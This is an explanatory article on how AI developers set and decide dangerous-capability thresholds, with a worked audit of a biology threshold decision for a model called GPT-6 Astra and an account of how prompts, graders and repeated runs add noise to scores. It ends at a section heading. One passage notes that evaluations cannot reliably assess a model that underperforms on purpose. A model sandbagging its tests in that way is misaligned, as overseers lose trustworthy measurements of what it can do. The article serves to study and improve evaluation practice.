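# Testing the assumptions behind dangerous-capability thresholds for AI

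## What capability thresholds are and how they are used

Companies that build the most capable AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm or that could make the models themselves hard to control. One evaluation might ask the model about virology experiments that went wrong. Another might give it a web browser with a known security flaw and check whether it can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The results matter because about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, which describe levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards the company will put in place when a model reaches them.

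A capability threshold is any description of an AI ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the term this way in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its comparison of such policies. A typical example is the "High" level for biology in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which a model reaches if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A threshold decision is the conclusion that a model has, has not or may have reached a capability threshold.

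No automated test can directly measure the ability described in that sentence about novices, so developers pick tests that they think track it and set a cut-off score on each one. OpenAI calls this cut-off an indicative threshold. For example, the cut-off is 54% on a set of 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that OpenAI published in September 2026. A score above the cut-off is only evidence that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, weighs the scores along with everything else it knows and recommends what to do.

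Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking task on its first try with a one-line prompt may succeed with ten tries, a debugger and an hour of computing time. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. METR found provisions on elicitation in seven company policies and provisions on accountability in twelve.

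The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. In one of Astra's protein-design tests, the harness supplied a small computing environment, Python and web search. A grader then marks the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the grader can be a short program that compares letters, but a free-text explanation of why an experiment failed needs a person or another AI model to grade it.

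Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model can score badly on a test even when it knows the answers. On a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the cut-off of 80%. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct, which gave a refusal-adjusted score of 90%. Testers can also use a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has trained or modified not to refuse.

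Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. If 20 of 100 novices complete a piece of laboratory work using only the internet, and 35 of another 100 complete it using both the internet and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift is closer than a quiz score to the risk the frameworks address, but it is much more expensive to measure.

### How the companies word their thresholds

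The wording below comes from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's is the oldest, from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it, and OpenAI confirmed the plan the same day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April 2026.

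OpenAI has two levels in each area it tracks. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means that a model poses a meaningful risk of opening an unprecedented kind of route to such harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum ability that a path requires. Since April it has also had "tracked capability levels" for lesser but still significant harm. Anthropic lists separate thresholds, each with its own description.

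OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a biology threshold for models that help people of modest skill or means, but the thresholds differ. A model meets OpenAI's if it enables a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known threat. It meets Anthropic's if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to create or obtain *and deploy* chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It meets Google DeepMind's if the uplift it gives actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. A model could plausibly meet one of these thresholds but not another.

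OpenAI's higher level, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment. A model meets Anthropic's second chemical and biological threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists (hundreds, say) and take a novel weapon from design to deployment. Anthropic defines a well-resourced team as one with something like a few million dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. The weapon must have the potential for consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

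For cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. A model with tools is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Google DeepMind's one-sentence definition of its cyber level requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale.

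The thresholds for AI research are the most quantitative. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research.

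Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Google DeepMind's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure given. It also has a further level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. If the OpenAI and Anthropic measures of speed are at all comparable, a sustained threefold acceleration would meet Anthropic's second test but fall short of OpenAI's.

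### What a threshold triggers

The table gives the main consequences. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The numbered security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Higher levels are meant to protect against stronger attackers.

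| Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security controls at the company's High standard. In biology and cyber, safeguards against misuse before outside release. In cyber, also safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. |
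| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The company's "ASL-3" protections, among them classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls, continual attack testing and security controls. |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, plus policy proposals for detecting such threats early. |
| Anthropic, automated research | Ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments, published risk reports. |
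| Google DeepMind, misuse levels | An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk, with a safety case, before outside release. Recommended security: level 2+. |
| Google DeepMind, AI research levels | The same review, extended to high-risk internal use. Recommended security: level 3 for acceleration, level 4 for automation. |

These commitments vary in firmness. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable models elsewhere are no better protected. OpenAI may relax its requirements when a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and its own protections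 stay stronger than the rival's.

A threshold decision can still restrict a developer's work and require a lot of computing power. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company took these steps before it had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

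### The compute triggers in law

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But the best-known numbers in those laws are a different kind of threshold, which is easy to confuse with capability thresholds.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The developer can argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and counts the computing used for later fine-tuning toward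 that total. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

These figures are based on how much computing went into a model, which a developer can estimate before running any tests. They don't measure danger, since a model above the threshold may be useless to a bomb-maker, while a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs may be dangerous but fall below it. Regulators use the figures to identify which models, and therefore which developers, are subject to further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

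Companies can also use capability thresholds to meet those duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with the Californian and European rules, sorts models into risk tiers. Its top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but the compliance document covers much smaller harms. It includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. The same description of capability seems unlikely to be the right threshold for both levels of harm.

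### Where the wording leaves room

The Critical cyber threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A benchmark measures the percentage of tasks a model solves, which doesn't establish how many systems count as "many", which ones are critical, or how hardened they must be.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for publicly known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent, severe flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of the protected area of a hardened browser and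 ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it chained several flaws together to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

That is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but the published account covers only one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. A strict reader of the threshold could say that this is not "many", and that a set of severe flaws cannot establish ability at "all severity levels". A more cautious reader could reply that a model able to do this to two hardened targets can very probably do it to others, and that a company that waits for a long list of broken systems has waited too long. The cautious reading looks like the better policy here, but the framework's wording does not settle which reading is correct. OpenAI's own summary of Critical is looser than the original. It replaces "critical systems" with "well-protected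 systems", and "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step".

The standard of proof for crossing a threshold is also unsettled. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. A developer that required positive proof could reach the opposite decision from the same results.

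OpenAI is not unusual in this. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold as part of its response. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It has also had to clarify what "double the rate of progress" meant after readers pointed out the ambiguity. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had passed the AI research threshold then in force, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

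Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires judgment. A framework with no room for judgment would probably be worse, since a developer could pass every listed test with a plainly dangerous model. But these judgments depend on many smaller choices, including the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts, the grader, the treatment of refusals, and the group of experts whose scores set the cut-off. Different evaluators could reasonably make each of these choices differently, which might change the threshold decision for the same model.

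## Writing out the steps from test score to threshold decision

An auditor who wants to know whether those choices matter has to start by writing them down. System cards usually give test scores, cut-offs for some tests and a conclusion, and the reader has to work out how the developer got from the scores to the conclusion. The auditor has to turn the decision into a function, a rule that takes definite inputs and returns one output. The auditor can then change an input and see whether the output changes.

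For a capability threshold, the function has eight steps:

1. Threat scenario: who might cause what harm with the model's help.
2. Bottleneck: the part of the scenario that those people can't currently manage.
3. Proxy test: a set of questions or tasks that stands in for the bottleneck.
4. Raw score: how much of the test the model gets right, given a prompt, a harness and a grader.
5. Adjusted score: the raw score after corrections, for example for refusals.
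6. Cut-off: the score at which the test counts as a warning.
7. Combination: the rule that turns the results of several tests into one.
8. Decision: what the developer concludes from the combined result and everything else it knows.

Each step can contain smaller functions. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, splits grading into two functions. A router assigns each logged conversation to a risk category, such as reconnaissance or data theft in a hacking test. A second language model then scores the conversation on several components of a rubric, each from zero to a fixed maximum. The categories, components and maximum are inputs too, because someone had to choose them.

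### OpenAI's biology decision on GPT-6 Astra

The September 2026 decision on Astra is a good case to practise on, because OpenAI published a number for most of the steps.

In the threat scenario, which comes from the High threshold described earlier, a novice uses the model to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results for the whole category. The chemical half of the rating therefore depends on the assumption that a model's skill in biology is a good enough guide to its skill in chemistry.

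OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is learning to work in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living material. Specifically, it means troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. "Hypothesise" is OpenAI's own word, and its wording allows for other main bottlenecks that these tests don't cover.

Four tests serve as proxies for that bottleneck. The virology test has 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. ProtocolQA has 108 open-ended questions about faulty protocols. The tacit knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published.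 TroubleshootingBench has 156 short-answer questions about 52 procedures that PhD scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work, so the answers shouldn't be online.

| Test | Reported score (%) | Refusal-adjusted score (%) | Cut-off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78 | 63.11 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36 | 45.37 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33 | 90.00 | 80 |
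| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44 | 63.46 | 36.4 |

OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, because Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong. But better prompting or fine-tuning might raise the score, so the auditor shouldn't treat it as a firm upper or lower limit.

Steps 5 to 7 fit in three lines. For each test, let *s* be the reported score, *r* the percentage of questions the model refused and *t* the cut-off. Then:

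- adjusted score: *a* = *s* + *r*
- warning: *w* = 1 if *a* > *t*, otherwise 0
- combined result: *n* = the sum of *w* over the four tests

For Astra, *n* = 3, since only ProtocolQA stays below its cut-off. A mechanical rule would rate the model High if *n* is at least some number *k*, but OpenAI's framework doesn't set *k*. The Astra decision shows only that three warnings out of four were enough. One might have been enough, or OpenAI might have hesitated at two, which is Astra's count without the refusal adjustment.

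The last step brings in evidence from outside the table. OpenAI also used red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful help out of the model), external testing and earlier wet-lab uplift studies. It decided, as a precaution, to treat Astra as High, and added that further uplift studies might change this. The full function is *D* = *J*(*n*, *E*), where *E* is the other evidence and *J* is the judgment of the people who decide. An auditor can calculate *n* but has no written rule for calculating *J*.

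OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (2025) introduced the precautionary High treatment for a product that could use a browser and a terminal, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product had met the threshold. The *GPT-5* card applied the same treatment to the next model. By the time of Astra, the rating mostly meant keeping existing safeguards in place. OpenAI has since kept the rating for the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that decision in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and notes that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly.

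OpenAI also decided that Astra was not Critical in biology, based on four other tests of how well it predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600 on packaging virus shells, 0.40 against 0.60 on how mutations change a protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 on which bat coronaviruses enter which cells. Where OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version, these are the better of the two results. On the fourth test, about viruses and bacteria evolving together, lower is better, and the best result was 12.58 against a cut-off of 9.40. Because none of the four results met the cut-off for a warning, OpenAI did not give Astra a Critical rating.

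An auditor should worry that a harmless model could pass the tests when checking the High rating, and that a dangerous model could fail them when checking the decision that Astra isn't Critical. The same list of steps covers both decisions, but different assumptions matter for each, and getting them wrong has different consequences.

### Listing the assumptions

At each step, the auditor writes down what the developer assumed and what else it could reasonably have assumed. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), makes a convenient template. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it report, among other things, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, who or what graded the answers, which safeguards were active during testing, and how human experts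 did. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy it fully with a poor test.

The auditor will find gaps in the model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. No report gave full details of how the testers had elicited the model's abilities. Where a report omits a detail, the sensible entry is "unknown", with a range, rather than an assumption that the testers did what a careful tester would have done.

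For Astra's High rating, the list might look like this. The third column contains suggestions, which another auditor could fairly dispute.

| Step | OpenAI's choice | Other defensible choices | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Hands-on laboratory skill | Planning or obtaining materials | New study |
| Model version | One that refuses some questions | Helpful-only version | Rerun |
| Elicitation | Several methods of prompting and scaffolding | More attempts, better tools, fine-tuning | Rerun |
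| Grading of free text | One set of marks | A second grader, or human experts | Regrade stored answers |
| Refusals | Count as correct | Count as wrong, or leave out | Recompute |
| Cut-off | 80th-percentile expert on three tests, expert consensus on one | A lower or higher percentile | Recompute from individual expert scores |
| Tests included | All four | Leave out the two that may be saturated | Recompute |
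| Combination | Three warnings were enough | Any one, a majority, or all | Recompute |
| Standard of proof | Precaution | Positive evidence of uplift | Policy choice |

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI suspects that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated, and is considering retiring both. These tests account for two of the three warnings.

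A workable rule is that an alternative is defensible if a competent evaluator could have chosen it before seeing the score, for a reason connected to the threat scenario. Such reasons are often documented. For example, OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model with a negligible rate of refusals, which is a good reason to include the helpful-only version among the alternatives. OpenAI's established practice is to count refusals as correct, while SecureBio leaves them out, which is how it got 57.8% for Astra on its virology test. An auditor should write down the ranges before calculating anything, because it is otherwise too easy to widen them until the decision changes or narrow them until it doesn't.

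### Leaving out variants that measure something else

Some changes to a test look like small technical choices but produce a different test. When OpenAI tested o3 on the virology questions, for example, it used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must find all the correct answers. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

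The second format is much harder than the first, and it shows an improvement that the first didn't. If an auditor put both formats into one range, o3's score would seem to swing by 15 points for no good reason. The cut-off of 31% comes from experts who answered the harder version, so it can't serve as a cut-off for the easier one. This mistake is hard to avoid entirely. Even Reed and colleagues' chart compares Gemini's scores on the easier version with experts' scores on the harder one, as their caption acknowledges. ProtocolQA raises the same problem, because OpenAI rewrote its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones and tested 19 scientists on the new version. Going back to multiple choice would require a new expert baseline.

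The auditor should also leave out scores from a model with all its public safeguards switched on. Those scores measure the help an ordinary user can get, which matters for deciding whether the safeguards work. But the High threshold depends on what the model can do, and a developer that used the safeguarded score would be assuming that nobody can get around the safeguards.

A useful test of each proposed variant is whether the cut-off would still make sense. It would if refusals were left out, at least when the refused questions aren't unusually hard, but not if the answer format changed.

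### What an auditor can rerun, recompute or only state

The last column of the assumptions table matters for planning, because the checks differ enormously in cost.

An auditor with the model's stored answers, the record of refusals and the individual expert scores can easily recompute the result under every scoring rule, cut-off and combination without running the model again. Sometimes the published figures are enough. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, 63.33% is 38 correct answers and 90% is 54, so OpenAI must have counted 16 refusals as correct. Without those 16, Astra answered 38 of 44 questions correctly, or 86%, which is still above the 80% cut-off. Regrading free-text answers takes more work because a person or a model has to read them all again, but it still doesn't need the original model.

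Changing the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or the model version means running the test again, which takes access, money and time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. OpenAI changed the model during that time. On a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, the first version SecureBio received refused 2.1% of requests with the outer classifiers off, and the updated version refused all of them. An auditor who mixed runs from the two versions could mistake a change in safety training for a change in ability. With so little time, it makes sense to recompute first and save reruns for inputs that could plausibly change the decision.

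Rerunning the four tests, whatever the prompts, can't show whether hands-on laboratory skill is what stops novices or whether novices can use the advice that earns a model a high score. All four tests depend on both premises, so three warnings out of four are weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be. A wet-lab uplift study would bear on the question, but that would be new research. Until someone does one, an auditor can say only that *if* laboratory skill is a main bottleneck and these tests track it, the High rating does or doesn't survive the other changes.

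### The case for declaring assumptions

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, argue that developers should have to do this work themselves. They start from the usual reasoning behind a finding of safety. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and infer from failure that the model is probably safe. That inference assumes that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that any model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

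Predicting the safety of future models takes further assumptions. For example, developers hope to see a milder "precursor" ability before the dangerous one, with enough time between the two to react. Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone can currently justify relying on that gap. They are more hopeful about testing existing models for misuse, since evaluators with unrestricted access could in principle outdo an attacker, than about testing models that act on their own, which might use methods no human would think of.

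They propose that regulation should make developers publish their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the justifications are inadequate, they say, development should stop. They also believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so the proposal comes close to a call for halting frontier development. A reader who rejects that conclusion can still support requiring a list of assumptions, because a list takes a developer little effort to write and an outsider can't check a decision properly without one.

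The necessity condition is particularly useful for examining the finding that Astra isn't Critical. It hardly affects the High rating, where OpenAI acted on success rather than failure. For the Critical finding, the condition requires that a model able to help an expert design a new pathogen would also do well at predicting how mutations affect SHP2, the human protein in one of the tests. OpenAI cautiously argues that this task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score "may indicate limited Critical capabilities". That is a reason to take the low score seriously, but it is far from showing that such a model would necessarily do well on the test.

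In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe what evaluations can't do even with more effort. They argue that failing a test never proves that a model lacks an ability, although passing proves that it has one. Their best example is a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of the tasks at first, but with a better harness it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on 100% with several attempts. They also argue that evaluations can't reliably forecast what later models will do, or assess a model that might underperform on purpose.

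This limits what an auditor can claim from a robustness check. If every assumption set contains the same weak harness, all of them may wrongly place a model below the threshold. "Fundamental" may be too strong a word for misuse, since evaluators need only do better than the likely attackers, as Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle. Even so, deciding that a model is below a threshold requires a much wider range of assumptions about elicitation than deciding that it is above.

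### Do the scores explain the conclusion?

Critics of the 2025 model reports complained that companies published results and conclusions without explaining how they were connected. In its o3 report, OpenAI judged its models to be on the cusp of the High biology threshold, though o3 had matched or beaten the experts on most of the tests. The critics wanted to know why such scores put the models near the threshold rather than past it, and what score would have changed the company's mind. Reed and colleagues' review supports the critics, since none of the three reports it examined stated concrete conditions under which its conclusions would be false. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others.

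Drawing on OpenAI's framework, one could reply that the critics expect too much of the cut-offs, which are only indicative. In reaching its "holistic judgment", the Safety Advisory Group also weighs how far it trusts each test, and it can order a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study, before deciding. Two of Astra's four High-level tests may be saturated, so a group that simply counted warnings would be ignoring what it knew about the tests.

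This justifies using judgment, but it doesn't justify leaving the judgment unexplained. OpenAI's framework also commits the company to publishing its reasoning for deployment decisions. The judgment has little to guide it, too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 10% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers, because its descriptions of unacceptable harm don't include probabilities. The criticism is weaker where the company chose the stricter rating as a precaution, since a mistake there mainly leads to unnecessary safeguards. It still applies fully to findings that a model is below a threshold, such as the finding that Astra isn't Critical in biology.

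*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI products, sets a modest standard that would partly meet the complaint. An evaluation record should state the decision rule, explain why it suits the harm in question, and name the person with authority to accept the remaining uncertainty. If no defensible threshold exists, evaluators shouldn't invent one from a score. OpenAI meets the requirement on authority, at least by office, since its leadership makes the final decision and a board committee oversees it. Its decision rule is harder to find. OpenAI expects that wet-lab studies could overturn Astra's High rating, but it hasn't said how small the uplift would have to be.

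## How much scores change with prompts, graders and repeated runs

Some of the assumptions on an auditor's list barely affect a score, while others change it by more than its distance from the cut-off. The margin of error that evaluators report with a score does little to distinguish them, because it usually covers only one kind of variation. It is calculated from the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the average over endless repetitions. For a test with *N* right-or-wrong questions and a score of *p*, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

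GPT-6 Astra's refusal-adjusted score on the 108 questions of ProtocolQA was 45%, below the cut-off of 54%. The formula gives a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% interval (about two standard errors either side) from 36% to 55%. ProtocolQA was the only High-level biology test on which Astra stayed below the cut-off, and another 108 questions of the same kind could plausibly have put it above. The interval is also calculated for a fixed prompt, harness and grader, so it would not reflect, for example, a more lenient grader adding five points.

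### Splitting the variation by source

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests that human raters mark. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and colleagues published a book on generalizability theory, which splits the variation in test results by source. The theory measures variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of independent sources add up to the total. The variance from one source is called a variance component.

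Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language models. His formula also has terms for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Without them, the variance of a mean score is:

Var(mean) = σ²(q)/*N* + σ²(p)/*P* + σ²(g)/*G* + σ²(qp)/*NP* + σ²(qg)/*NG* + σ²(pg)/*PG* + σ²(e)/*NPG* + σ²(r)/*NPGR*

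*N* is the number of questions, *P* the number of prompts, *G* the number of graders and *R* the number of runs of each combination. Each σ² is a variance component:

| Component | Where the variation comes from | Shrinks with more questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Question (q) | Some questions are harder than others | Yes |
| Prompt (p) | One wording raises or lowers the whole score | No |
| Grader (g) | One grader is stricter than another | No |
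| Question × prompt (qp) | A wording helps on some questions and hurts on others | Yes |
| Question × grader (qg) | Graders disagree about particular answers | Yes |
| Prompt × grader (pg) | A wording suits one grader better than another | No |
| Leftover (e) | Particular combinations of all three | Yes |
| Run (r) | The same set-up gives a different result next time | Yes |

An evaluator who used one prompt and one grader can't estimate the three components marked "No". For example, a prompt that lowers a model's score by four points produces the same data as a model that is four points weaker.

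An auditor can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores by running a small crossed pilot, which tests every combination of question, prompt and grader several times. The prompt variants must keep the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method the same. A mixed model, a kind of regression that treats questions and prompts as random draws from larger pools, then splits the variation among the sources. Dividing one source's variance by the total variance gives a share much like the first-order index of global sensitivity analysis. Including that source's interactions with the others gives something like the total-order index.

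Once the auditor has the components, they can put other values of *N*, *P*, *G* and *R* into the formula to predict a design's precision before paying to run it.

### A worked example

Suppose a pilot gives a variance of 0.10 for questions, 0.0009 for prompts and 0.0016 for graders, and assume for simplicity that there are no interactions or run noise. The prompt and grader variances correspond to standard deviations of 3 and 4 percentage points. Although they are much smaller than the question variance, a test with only one prompt and one grader does not reduce them by averaging.

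| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, usual formula | √(0.10/200) | 2.2 points |
| 200 questions, one prompt, one grader | √(0.0005 + 0.0009 + 0.0016) | 5.5 points |
| 400 questions, one prompt, one grader | √(0.00025 + 0.0009 + 0.0016) | 5.2 points |
| 200 questions, three prompts, three graders | √(0.0005 + 0.0003 + 0.00053) | 3.7 points |

Doubling the number of questions barely reduces the standard error, and even an infinite number would leave it at 5 points. Adding two prompts and two graders reduces it far more, without requiring 200 new expert questions.

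If a model scores 46% on the original test, where the cut-off is 54%, the full interval runs from 35% to 57%, which includes the cut-off. The usual interval runs from about 42% to 50%, which makes the model look safely below the cut-off.

The usual interval becomes more misleading as a test gets larger, because it narrows around a score that still depends on one prompt and one grader. Messing simulated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 matches, intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time contained it 78% of the time.

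### Repeating the run

Evaluators measure variation between repeated runs most often, because they only have to run the test again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, with three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was still above 1.5 points at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always chooses its most likely next word. The agents' attempts diverged within the first few percent of their output, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

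Scores on other tests vary less between repeated runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, the standard deviation over three rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, and the order of the eight agents hardly changed. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), Astra attempted each of 50 computer-use tasks five times at low reasoning effort and got the same partial-credit score every time on 48 of them.

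When scores vary a lot between runs, averaging out the noise takes many runs, because the noise falls only with the square root of the number of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a real gain of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

Repeating a test can't show how the score would change with different questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time and gets 50 right. Its score has no run noise, but would typically differ by about 5 points on another 100 questions of the same kind.

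Wang also found that when evaluators compare two models, run noise is usually larger than question noise, so averaging over runs makes the comparison much more precise. Question noise is smaller in these comparisons because both models answer the same questions, and a hard question lowers both scores. A published cut-off doesn't fall when the questions are hard, so averaging over runs helps less when evaluators compare a model's score with a threshold.

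Messing points out that several well-known benchmarks report only the spread between reruns. OpenAI does the same in its GPT-5 system card, where it resamples the model's attempts at each problem and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, the published intervals don't overlap for four of the sixteen pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing allowed for the choice of questions and harness, the intervals overlapped for all sixteen. He estimated that variation in how well particular models suit particular harnesses has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the size of the prompt and grader effects in the worked example.

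### When a model marks the answers

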